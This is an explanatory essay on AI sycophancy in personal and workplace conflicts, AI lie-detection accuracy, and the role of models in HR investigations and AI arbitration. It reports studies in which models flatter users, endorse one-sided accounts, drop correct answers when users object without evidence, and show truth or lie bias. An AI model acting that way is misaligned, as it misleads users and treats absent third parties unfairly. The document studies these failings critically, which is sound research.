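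*What Did They Mean?* (2026) compared how versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini responded to ambiguous social situations. The models' answers followed the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The more useful finding is that 63 of the 72 answers hedged with words like "maybe" but were still built entirely around one interpretation. For example, a user who asks why Carl was staring at the count sheet may get "perhaps he was avoiding you", followed by four paragraphs on how to deal with a supervisor who avoids people.

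*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning before answering reduces a model's sycophancy but can also mask it, for example by listing only the advantages of the option the model has chosen. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### When each side asks alone

Wendy and Carl might each describe the stock meeting to a chatbot that evening without seeing the other's version. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation with 1,591 pairs of posts. One post in each pair came from the same Reddit forum, where the community had judged its author not to be in the wrong. GPT-4o wrote the other post from the opposite side. On average, eleven models told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts.

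| Model | Told both sides they were not in the wrong | Accepted both sides' framing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 80% |

For the first column, the models could answer only that the writer was or was not in the wrong. For the second, they replied freely, and the researchers counted replies that adopted the writer's assumptions without question. GPT-5 gave few contradictory verdicts but usually accepted both descriptions of the conflict. If Wendy asks how to handle a supervisor who is trying to push her out, a model can accept her framing just by answering the question as she put it, without calling her right.

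Favoritism toward the user explains only part of the 48%. Unlike the Wikipedia arguments, the two posts contain different text, and people usually leave out facts that make them look bad. A model that believes each story as written could reasonably excuse both writers. When the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, GPT-4o flattered the writers less, offering emotional validation to both sides in 29% of conflicts instead of 69%. But third-person wording can't restore what Carl left out, and GPT-4o still excused both sides in 35% of conflicts, compared with 40% before. Llama 3.3 70B did not improve at all on that measure.

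Legal advice can make a one-sided story look stronger than it is. In simulated consultations, *DLawBench* (2026) found that models took the client's account as the premise of their analysis and then used legal knowledge to support it. Their advice can read like a professional memo even though nobody has checked the facts. An employee might attach it to a grievance, or a housing association's treasurer might forward it to the board as independent advice.

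### What agreement does to the person asking

Sycophancy originally meant agreeing with a user's stated opinion, such as a wrong answer to a geography question. Agreeing with a user about a conflict can also affect someone outside the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often models approve of what users did and how that approval affects people.

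Across eleven models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts where the Reddit community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, models affirmed the poster 51% of the time. The community had also read only the poster's version, so its verdict doesn't establish who was at fault, but its members still found enough in that version to criticize.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with an approving or disapproving chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

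| After approval, compared with disapproval | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, where they presumably already had firmer views. On a seven-point scale, approval raised their belief that they were right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make amends by half a point. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval.

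The experiments had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from approval making people more stubborn and how much from disapproval making them more contrite. Apologizing less is also not always bad. If Greg harassed Nadia, she owes him no apology, and a chatbot that persuaded her to give one would have done harm. The finding is more worrying for someone like Carl. A quick "I was talking about the count, but I can see how it sounded" might have ended the dispute in March, and he is less likely to say it after a chatbot has told him that Wendy overreacted.

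Approving replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect. People did not notice the bias. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the approving and disapproving replies as equally objective. The models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. Carl may therefore come to mediation believing he has consulted an impartial third party.

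People also like agreement. Participants trusted the approving model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, 2026), a majority chose a sycophantic style because it made them feel most understood, not because the advice was better. Developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, so training can build this preference into the model. *ELEPHANT* examined three datasets of such choices and found emotional validation in 38% of the preferred answers to requests for advice and 33% of the rejected ones, a small difference that training applies many times.

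### An objection after the answer

People who make one-sided requests often write back after the first reply. Suppose a model tells Carl that the file does not show whether he insulted Wendy, and he types, "Are you sure? I think she made it up." He has added no evidence, but the model may now agree with him.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) studied why models give in to such objections although they often judge competing arguments well. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected answers on which the models disagreed. Then either a user raised the opposing answer as an objection after the model had answered, or the model received its own earlier answer and the opposing one together and chose the more accurate.

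Models accepted the opposing answer more often when the same argument was presented as an objection. They also accepted it more often when the objection included detailed reasoning, even if that reasoning led to a wrong answer. Casual remarks such as "I think the answer is C" swayed them more than a formal critique did, despite offering little or no justification.

The likely explanation is that an objection both offers an alternative answer and shows that the user is unhappy with the first one. A model trained to satisfy people has a reason to respond to that unhappiness, whatever the merits of the alternative. When both answers arrive together, neither comes with a complaint, and the model can compare them directly. The experiment shows that presentation matters, but it didn't test this explanation.

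Changing an answer isn't always a mistake. The researchers chose questions so that the model's first answer was wrong about half the time, and in those cases the model should have changed it. Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) used a stricter test in *From Fact to Judgment*. After a model had correctly judged a factual claim, they replied only that its answer was incorrect. Accuracy fell substantially in all five small models tested, and since the objection contained no evidence, every change was an error.

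Rabbani and colleagues also changed the question from whether a statement was correct to whether the speaker was correct. GPT-4o mini then rejected 67.3% of false claims, down from 80.3%. This resembles truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. An officer should therefore ask whether the door log supports the time in Carl's statement rather than whether Carl is right.

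When Carl objects to a draft summary, the officer can treat the objection as part of Carl's account. If Carl writes that Wendy was not facing him, the officer should add that to the file with its date, ask Wendy about it, and give a model both accounts in a new conversation. If Carl writes only that the summary is unfair, the officer has nothing to add yet and should ask him which sentence is wrong.

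### When favoring the user costs someone else

In most tests of sycophancy, a model can please the user without anyone else losing, but a workplace finding for Wendy is also a finding against Carl. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, built this conflict into a bet between the user and a friend, with the model declaring the winner. If the user bet that Kilimanjaro is taller than Everest, the model can please the user only by wrongly ruling against the friend.

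They used 100 factual questions, swapped who held the correct answer and whose claim came first, and repeated every prompt 50 times. These averages, calculated from their results, cover both orders.

| Model | Wrongly sided with the user | Wrongly sided with the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 18% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 15% |
| Mistral Large | 6% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3% | 17% |

Gemini and GPT-4o favored the user, while Claude and Mistral made most of their mistakes against the user. The bias against the user disappeared when the researchers removed the bet and had the user ask only "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?", so it was not a general habit of disagreeing. Ben Natan and Tsur suspect that training in fairness made the two models overcompensate when somebody else stood to lose, but they did not test this.

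All four models also favored whichever claim came last. Gemini wrongly sided with the user 12.5% of the time when the user's claim came first and 23.9% when it came second. When a person pastes in a colleague's email and then adds a rebuttal, the rebuttal is both the user's claim and the last one.

The results show that the bias can go either way, although bets about mountains have known answers and these models are from 2025 or earlier. If Nadia says she is the complainant, some models may believe her too readily and others may be harder on her than on Greg.

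For that reason, telling a model to be tough on the user is a poor remedy. *ELEPHANT* tested instructions to be less validating, and the models stopped affirming users even when affirmation was appropriate. When the instructions included "when it is appropriate to do so", the models tended to apply them to nearly every prompt or to almost none.

It is better to keep the model from knowing which side the user is on. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) explores this approach with 60 two-party disputes, including workplace conflicts, in which the same position is presented sometimes as "my" opinion and sometimes as "theirs". An officer can do something similar by labeling both people neutrally, and can check the answer by swapping the parties. Neither method helps if Carl's account is the only one in the file.

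### Supporting someone without judging the other person

One could object that this is the wrong thing to expect of a chatbot. Suppose Nadia writes at midnight that Greg made sexual remarks to her, that she felt trapped, and that she can't face work tomorrow. She needs support. If the chatbot answers by asking why she waited three days to mention it, she may close the window and never tell anyone.

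That objection is right about how to treat Nadia. A chatbot isn't investigating Greg, and she doesn't have to prove anything to get help. But that doesn't mean the chatbot should confirm what Greg did or why. It can accept what Nadia says about her feelings without reservation, because she knows them far better than anyone else does, but her claims about what Greg said and intended concern someone who isn't there to answer.

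| What the user writes | A reply that supports the user | A reply that also endorses a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia: "I felt trapped in there." | That sounds frightening. Is there somebody who could be with you tonight? | Greg trapped you in that room. |
| Wendy: "Carl wants me gone." | It's hard to go to work when you feel unwanted. What has he said or done? | Carl is clearly trying to push you out. |
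| Carl: "She's lying to ruin me." | Waiting for the outcome of a complaint is stressful, and you'll have a chance to give your side. | Wendy invented this to damage your career. |

The replies in the middle column are at least as warm as those on the right. Researchers also separate tone from verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) compares models' answers to first-person and third-person versions of a conflict and doesn't count a sympathetic opening as a change of verdict if the answer still calls the act wrong.

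In one of the *Science* experiments, the researchers varied both the tone and the content of the reply. People felt more right and were less willing to make amends when the reply approved of what they had done, but a warm, informal style made no reliable difference to either. A developer could therefore keep an AI system's replies warm without having them approve of what the user did.

Emotional users may need that separation most. Li and colleagues added a note about how the user had recently been feeling. When the note mentioned loneliness, models withheld criticism in a further 12.9% of the posts they had judged unfavorably, on average across the seven models. The increase was 10.3 percentage points for distress and 7.8 even for joy. Suppose Carl writes that he hasn't slept since the complaint and is about to email the whole warehouse that Wendy is a liar. He deserves sympathy, but he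 also needs somebody to tell him not to send the email.

Endorsing Nadia's account can hurt her too. If the AI replies that Greg trapped her, it does the same damage as the claim in the AI-drafted complaint that he kept her in the room. A reply that keeps to her own words protects her evidence and is fair to Greg.

Avoiding the question doesn't solve the problem, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval. If Nadia asks whether Greg is a predator, the model should explain that it can't determine this from one conversation. It can still tell her that explicit sexual remarks from a supervisor are serious, and that if he made them, she has good reason to report him. That judgment depends on her account, so the model should keep the "if" in any text she might forward.

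She can get most of the help she needs before anyone decides what happened. The chatbot can ask whether she feels safe, suggest that she write down tonight what she remembers and save any messages, and explain how to reach HR or an outside adviser. None of this would be unfair to Greg if her account turned out to be mistaken.

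## Can a model tell who is lying?

When Greg denies making the remarks, the HR officer might paste his denial into a chatbot and ask whether he is lying. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested how well a model answers that kind of question. Across 12 studies, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash made more than 19,000 judgments about whether people in recordings were telling the truth. Some of the people denied cheating in a game, and others described their feelings about friends.

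The researchers varied the length of the recordings, whether the model received video or only sound, and the share of people who were lying. They also gave the model different personas, such as an FBI analyst or a first-year college student.

Gemini did best on feelings about friends, where it was right 57.7% of the time and judged 71.7% of the speakers truthful. But in the cheating interviews, it called more than three quarters of the people liars. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an article from Markowitz's university, reports that in one study the model recognized 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Accuracy was about 42.7% on longer interviews and fell to 15.9% when the researchers used a realistic share of lies, because most of the people were then honest and the model called most of them liars. Human judges score over 70% on interviews like these.

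People usually do much worse than that. Cohen's *Can AI detect when a person is lying* puts their average accuracy at around 54%, only slightly better than a coin toss. It also reports that the personas changed how suspicious Gemini was but didn't make it meaningfully more accurate.

Greg's denial resembles the cheating denials, so a model with these habits would probably call him a liar whether or not he made the remarks. The experiments didn't set a complainant's account against a respondent's, and another model might tend to believe denials. Either way, the officer would see only a verdict and some reasons for it, with no sign of how the model treats denials in general.

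### Truth bias and the wording of the question

Researchers usually measure truth bias as the share of statements that a judge calls truthful. If half the statements are lies, a share above 50% shows truth bias and a share below 50% shows lie bias. In Markowitz and Hancock's *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (2024), people called 59% to 64% of statements truthful, while early language models called 67% to 99% truthful. A judge who calls every statement truthful will still be right half the time in a balanced test, so accuracy alone can hide an extreme bias.

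In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) tested eight newer models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using three prompts for a total of 4,800 judgments. One prompt asked neutrally whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. Another first warned that the text might be deceptive or truthful. These are the results for six of the models, including three "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

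| Model | Called truthful, neutral prompt | Called truthful, prompt with warning | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Accuracy, prompt with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 57.5% | 49.5% | 67.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 93.0% | 54.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 66.5% | 29.0% | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 92.5% | 69.0% | 52.5% | 61.0% |
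| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 54.0% | 50.5% |

Across all three prompts, the reasoning models judged an average of 59.3% of the reviews truthful, compared with 71.0% for the non-reasoning models. Barkett and colleagues suggest that reasoning step by step interrupts a tendency to believe. That may be right, but R1 was more truth-biased than V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. Another reasoning model, o4-mini, caught only 7% of the lies under the neutral prompt. Three pairs of models are too few to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences in training.

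The change in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers is more worrying for an investigation. It classified two thirds of the reviews as truthful under the neutral prompt and fewer than a third after the warning, and its accuracy fell by ten points. An officer who asks "Is Nadia telling the truth?" could get a different answer from one who asks "Could Nadia be making this up?", even though her statement hasn't changed.

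Barkett and colleagues also interpret the tendency to accept lies as sycophancy, but their experiment doesn't establish that, because the hotel reviewers were not the ones talking to the model.

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave expert theories about lying to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court transcripts and cheating interviews. They judged each one under seven theories, with and without relevant passages from the theory's main publications. Accuracy was 54.6% without the passages and 54.5% with them.

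Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% across theories, but the share of statements the models called truthful ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. That share was lowest with the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that can be checked, and highest with truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest and mostly believe each other. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for answering when they couldn't tell whether someone was lying, but didn't make them better at detecting lies.

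One of the models' better results shows why the share of lies matters. Using truth-default theory, they were right about 74% of the time on one set of cheating interviews. But 84% of the interviewees were honest, so a program that always answered "truthful" would have scored higher.

### The best detectors

Classifiers trained on statements already labeled true or false detect lies better than most chatbots do. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 3,653 such models from 25 years of research. Their average accuracy was 74.4% with equal numbers of truths and lies, well above what people manage unaided and slightly above the roughly 70% people reach when they code statements by hand with structured methods.

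Newer technology has helped surprisingly little. Language models trained further for the task beat older statistical methods by 3.5 percentage points, while large models that were only prompted did 1.2 points worse. Loconte and colleagues describe a ceiling of 70% to 75%, which they think current research practices are unlikely to raise.

Some individual results are higher. Markowitz and Levine mention a study in which models reached nearly 80% on transcripts from real trials. The labels for such transcripts usually come from the outcome of the case, so a model may partly be predicting whom the court believed. Another classifier reached 77.3% on interviews with unexpected questions, compared with 54.7% for untrained judges and 59.4% for experts, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025). This large improvement suggests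 that good questions give a detector more useful information.

High accuracy often doesn't carry over to new material. Researchers tested only 24% of the models in the review on an independent dataset, and accuracy fell by up to 4.7 points on average. Accuracy can fall to chance when the subject changes, as it did when researchers trained a classifier on dishonest opinions and tested it on dishonest statements about people's intentions. The strongest models of late 2026 may generalize better, but a statement's wording may not contain enough information to show whether its author is lying.

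### When most of the accused are honest

A detector's accuracy on a test with equal numbers of liars and honest people is a poor guide to how many honest people it would accuse in a workplace. Suppose 1,000 employees give statements, 10% of them are lying, and a detector is right 60% of the time about liars and honest people alike. It flags 60 of the 100 liars and 360 of the 900 honest people, so 86% of the people it flags are honest.

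These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows what share of workplace statements are lies. Each row of the table applies a different detector to the same 1,000 employees. Two rows use rates from the experiments, though there is no reason to expect those rates in a workplace.

| Detector | Liars flagged, of 100 | Honest people flagged, of 900 | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
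| Right 60% of the time about both | 60 | 360 | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash's rates in one cheating study | 86 | 725 | 89% |
| o3's best rates on hotel reviews | 75 | 234 | 76% |
| Right 90% of the time about both | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Gemini caught 86% of the lies, but it also flagged about 81% of the honest people. A flag from Gemini therefore has a likelihood ratio of less than 1.1 and is nearly worthless as evidence, though a seller could truthfully advertise the 86% figure. The 60% detector flags 60% of liars and 40% of honest people, so its ratio is 1.5.

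Somebody has already challenged the statements in a dispute, so lies may well be more common among them than in a random sample. If the officer starts with even odds that Greg is lying, a flag with a ratio of 1.5 raises the probability to 60%, which might look like enough for a finding under the preponderance standard. But the ratio would have come from tests on other people talking about other things, and if the detector flags most denials, the true ratio for Greg's denial could be close to 1.

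Running the detector on both accounts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Wendy and Carl are both honest and remember the stock meeting differently. If the 60% detector's errors on the two statements are independent, it will flag exactly one of them 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The officer would then see one honest person cleared and the other accused of lying.

### Laboratory lies and workplace accounts

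In many experiments, researchers assign people to lie by inventing a story. Of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, 64% focused on fabrication and 42% used fake reviews. Someone reviewing a hotel they never stayed at has to make up the whole visit. But Greg did attend the meeting with Nadia, so he could describe the room, the agenda and the phone call accurately and lie only about the remarks.

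*When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) studied this kind of lie with 2,088 statements about events in people's own lives. A typical deceptive statement was two thirds true, and the false third came largely from the person's past experiences. A language model trained for the task distinguished these statements from truthful ones only 64% of the time. Even if a model correctly judged Greg's whole statement deceptive, that would not show which sentence was false. He might have lied about arriving late rather than about harassing Nadia.

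The genuine reviews in the popular hotel dataset came from Tripadvisor, while paid crowdworkers wrote the fake ones, so a model may learn to distinguish the two groups of writers rather than truth from lies. Barkett and colleagues used these reviews, so o3's 74.5% may overstate how well it detects lies. They acknowledge that the models may also have seen the reviews in training, though they doubt this affected the results.

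Researchers also need to know which statements are lies. Only 12% of the reports used tasks where researchers could verify this fully, such as describing a video. About 26% inferred it, for example from court decisions or human impressions. An employer testing a detector on its own complaints would also need to know who had lied. If it treated past findings as the correct answers, it would be measuring how often the detector agreed with its investigators, including when they were wrong.

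The stakes also differ. A participant may lose a small bonus for an unconvincing lie, while Greg could lose his job even if he is honest. Fear can change how people tell a true story, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish fear from guilt, nor can an investigator who relies on demeanor or motive.

### Honest mistakes

Loconte and colleagues count only deliberate attempts to mislead as deception, so even a perfect lie detector would clear a person who sincerely misremembers.

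John Dean mistakenly remembered Nixon complimenting him. If Neisser is right that this self-serving memory was sincere, Dean would have passed such a test when he described the compliment. Wendy and Carl would also pass if they are both sincere, and the officer would still have to work out what Carl said.

A detector can also correctly identify a lie and still mislead the officer about the event. Suppose Priya heard Carl insult Wendy but falsely claims to have been standing beside him, because she thinks nobody will believe a witness at the back. A verdict of "deceptive" would be correct, but if the officer then discarded her entire account, the investigation would lose a witness who heard the insult. A seating plan or another person's recollection of where she stood would show that she lied about her position, but wouldn't settle what she heard.

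### What people do with an accusation by AI

Even an unreliable verdict can influence the person who reads it. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this with written statements about people's weekend plans. Each participant wrote one true statement and one false one, and could earn £2 if a reader believed the lie. The classifier that the researchers trained on these statements was right 67% of the time.

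Then 2,040 other people each judged one statement. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the author a bonus, and they earned £0.50 for a correct judgment. Some had no detector, some always saw its verdict, and some could buy the verdict for £0.05. In a fourth group, people could ask to buy it, but the researchers withheld it and refunded them.

| Group | Accused the author of lying | Judged correctly |
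|---|---|---|
| No detector | 19% | 46% |
| Verdict always shown | 30% | 56% |
| Verdict available to buy | 32% | 51% |
| Verdict requested but withheld, or not requested | 23% | 48% |

People accused authors of lying more often when they could see the detector's verdict. Half the statements were lies and people without the detector accused too few authors, so the increase isn't necessarily bad. But in a workplace where most people are honest, the same increase could produce many more false accusations.

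Choosing to ask for a verdict made people much more likely to act on it. When people saw a "lie" verdict they had not requested, 40% accused the author, compared with 85% of those who had bought the verdict. The buyers were probably not much more suspicious to begin with, since people whose requests the researchers refused did not make reliably more accusations than those who never asked. An officer who types "Is Greg lying?" has also chosen to ask, and may be just as ready to accept the answer.

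The 2025 experiment by Loconte and colleagues seems to contradict this. They showed 373 people verdicts from a fictitious AI on short accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed work deadlines. Some learned that the AI was 54% accurate and others that it was 89%. Each verdict appeared on a sliding scale that also showed the AI's confidence, and participants marked their own judgment on an identical scale.

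On a 100-point scale, people moved an average of 19 points toward "truthful" when the AI had called a statement a lie, but only 5 points toward "lie" when it had called a statement truthful. They moved further from accusations when the AI expressed more confidence, and generally had less trust in the less accurate AI.

This resistance made people's judgments less accurate than the AI's when the AI was good. Loconte and colleagues measured how well the people's and the AI's scores separated truths from lies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The accurate AI scored 0.90, but people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. With the inaccurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

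Part of the confidence effect comes from how the researchers measured disagreement. If the AI places a statement at the far end of the scale, someone who ignores it and chooses the middle will be much further from its verdict than if it had been unsure. This can't explain the whole effect, because the size of people's disagreement did not grow reliably with confidence when the AI called statements truthful. But people who tend to believe others would end up far from a confident accusation even if its confidence had not put them off.

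The two experiments also tested different things. Von Schenk and colleagues compared people who had a detector with people who did not. Loconte and colleagues had no group without an AI, so they could not tell whether the AI's accusations made people more suspicious. Someone who saw "almost certainly a lie" and settled on "probably a lie" could count as resisting the AI, even if they would have believed the author without it. In the von Schenk experiment, most people who saw an unrequested "lie" verdict also rejected it, yet accusations still rose by more than half.

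Other design differences may also explain why the results differed. Von Schenk's participants had to choose yes or no, while the slider in the later experiment let people partly follow an accusation. People who pay for a verdict probably intend to use it, whereas everyone in the later experiment received one automatically. Setionago (2026) points out in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* that the later participants also had no real-world incentive to be accurate. No one has tested these differences separately, so we can't tell which mattered most.

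Two findings give no support for relying on a human reviewer to correct a lie detector. In von Schenk's study, people who always saw the classifier's verdicts were more accurate than people without them, but less accurate than the classifier alone. Loconte and colleagues describe earlier work in which a classifier was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts. An officer handling a real complaint would also not know whether to trust the detector more or less.

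Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a detector may let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto the software. An officer who would hesitate to write "I think Nadia is lying" may find it easier to write that the system flagged her statement. Nadia could ask the officer to explain their own judgment, but the officer may not be able to explain why the system flagged her statement.

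## Record, weigh or decide: how far a model should go

An officer who knows not to ask a chatbot whether Greg is lying must still decide what else to use it for. The model could summarize the two accounts, assess the evidence for each, or write the finding. Published advice supports three different limits on its role.

| Limit | Who interviews | Who weighs the evidence | Who reaches the conclusion |
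|---|---|---|---|
| Organize only | A person | A person | A person |
| Weigh openly | A person | The model, and then a person who checks its reasons | A person |
| Interview and conclude | The model | The model | The model |

### Organizing the evidence and nothing more

SHRM says people should conduct interviews, assess credibility and decide outcomes. The best reason it gives comes from Jacqueline Schafer, the founder of Clearbrief, who does not want AI to take the first pass at these judgments because its suggestion may influence whoever reads it. Henderson argues in HR Dive that AI may not recognize a red flag or a red herring in a statement. Henderson's objection gets weaker as models improve, but Schafer's probably gets stronger, because people will have more reason to trust the suggestion.

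When a model only organizes the evidence, people can also find its mistakes. SHRM gives the hypothetical example of a report that cites seven inappropriate emails from a manager, two of which the AI tool has misidentified. If each citation links to its source, the investigator can open those two emails and see that somebody else sent them. The investigator can't check a judgment like "Nadia is more credible" this way, because there is no single document to check it against.

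The weakness of this limit is that organizing evidence involves choosing what to include. SHRM lets AI identify the facts and handbook rules that relate to an allegation. If a tool puts 40 of 5,000 emails into a timeline, it has treated the other 4,960 as less relevant, and the investigator may never read them. Even customized tools don't understand a company's culture or the people involved, as Crossley and colleagues point out, so some of those choices will be wrong. If an officer forbids the model to weigh evidence, it may still do so when it selects what to include, without giving its reasons.

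### Weighing the evidence where people can see it

The best argument for letting a model weigh evidence openly is that people can check its reasoning. "The text to Nadia's friend supports her account, because she sent it three weeks before the performance plan" is a claim the officer can check and reject. If the model only implies this by putting the text at the top of a summary, the officer has no stated claim to dispute. Open weighing also helps people without training, such as a club secretary who has never had to assess evidence.

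Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* why deciding between conflicting accounts is hard for a model even in court. Training on legal texts doesn't help a model work out whether someone was in a particular place at a particular time. Courts also have rules on the burden of proof, which determine who loses when the evidence is insufficient. A model that just picks the likelier story skips them. Judges need these rules because they must decide every case, but a workplace investigator can report that the evidence is inconclusive. A model asked "Whose account is stronger?" will still tend to name somebody unless the investigator tells it that "neither" is an acceptable answer.

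Linna and Linna analyze what legal reasoning requires but do not test how well models reason. They recommend using AI in simple cases first and investing in better methods before extending it to complex cases.

In the experiments with thirteen models, GPT-5.4 could always identify which observer had the better record, but this rarely changed its choice. A model can therefore give the officer a good reason that had little to do with its answer. The officer should check whether the reason is true and relevant, but should not assume it explains how the model reached its answer.

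### Letting a vetted tool interview and conclude

Knapp and colleagues at the employment law firm Fisher Phillips go furthest. They would let a properly vetted tool interview witnesses, synthesize findings, draw conclusions and draft the report.

The first arguments for going that far are cost and delay. Professional transcription can cost hundreds of dollars per interview, according to HR Dive. *AI in Workplace Investigations*, by a firm of investigators, describes report writing as often the most time-consuming part of the work and the one that causes the most delay. Delay harms both sides, because Greg may be suspended while Nadia avoids the office, and everyone's memory gets worse. A chatbot could interview six witnesses on the evening of the complaint, before they have talked to each other, which a two-person HR department can't do.

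Consistency is another advantage. A chatbot with a fixed script asks Greg and Nadia the same questions in the same tone, and it has no personal ties to either of them. Human investigators have biases of their own, such as the Dutch detectives' distrust of new details. For many complaints, the realistic alternative to a model is an overworked, untrained manager or a housing association treasurer who lives next door to the respondent.

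This evidence supports using chatbots for some interviews, since the experiments found that chatbots that only ask questions and store the answers did about as well as people. It gives much weaker support for letting a model draw conclusions. A model's answer can change with the order of the statements or with which person is labeled "Me", so it treats people consistently only if officers enter the evidence in the same way. Its mistakes also spread further than those of a biased manager, who affects one workplace, because a model that rates short denials as less credible would do so for every employer that used it.

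Much also depends on what "properly vetted" means. An employer can check a transcript against the recording, but a model's conclusions about private conversations are as hard to check as a lie detector's results.

### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties accept an arbitrator's decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that administers such cases, now offers a process in which AI drafts the decision. This process is closest to the middle limit, where the model weighs evidence and a person decides.

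The service opened in November 2025 for construction disputes, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It has since added other commercial disputes, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page. It handles only two-party cases argued entirely in documents, and both parties must agree to use it.

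It is unclear whether the documents-only limit excludes questions of credibility. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) thinks it excludes any case that depends on witness testimony or credibility. But the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) let each side submit a written statement and do not mention credibility. If a tiler writes that the builder agreed by phone to pay an extra $4,000, and the builder writes that he did not, the case is documents-only but still depends on whom to believe. The AAA can remove cases that don't fit the platform and might remove this one, but no rule requires it to. In October 2025, the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the answer "not yet" on complex or subjective disputes.

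A human arbitrator signs every award. The AI first summarizes each side's submissions, and the parties can correct the summaries. It then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. The AI also picks the arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's list, though the parties can object.

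Under the association's rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, while the association's website says the tool does not decide cases on its own. Both descriptions are defensible, because only the signed award is binding. Still, an arbitrator who starts with a preliminary decision has to find a reason to change it. The parties never see the analysis or the draft, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the award or approved it unchanged.

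Employers could usefully copy the stage where parties correct the summaries, so that Nadia and Greg could each check the summary of their own account before anyone relied on it. Hiding the model's analysis from them would be a mistake, because Greg can't answer an argument he has never seen.

The AAA advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Those figures must have come from testing, because the AAA published them before the launch and the AI arbitrator had still not issued an award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* gives a reduction from 60–75 days to 30–45, or 40–50%. It also reports that the AAA expects to expand into employment law eventually. Many employment disputes depend on what someone said in a meeting, so the documents-only limit would then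 exclude much less.

A signature doesn't prove that the person who signed made the decision. In April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitration award in a dispute between a care providers' association and a public health body. The arbitrator had relied on legal sources that did not exist, and *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court held he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" to AI. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, the court annulled the award because the process was unfair, and an error of law would not have been enough. Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that the court would let an award stand if the arbitrator had used AI only minimally or in a secondary role.

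That arbitrator was caught because the sources were fake. If an HR officer signs a model's reasoning about Nadia and Greg, everything it cites may be real, so nobody may notice that the officer never weighed the evidence.

### How a summary becomes a verdict

A model can also favor one side without drafting any decision. Here are two ways it could summarize the same file on Nadia's complaint.

| Choice | Summary that favors Nadia | Summary that favors Greg |
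|---|---|---|
| Order | Opens with her text to a friend and ends with her performance plan | Opens with her performance plan and ends with the text |
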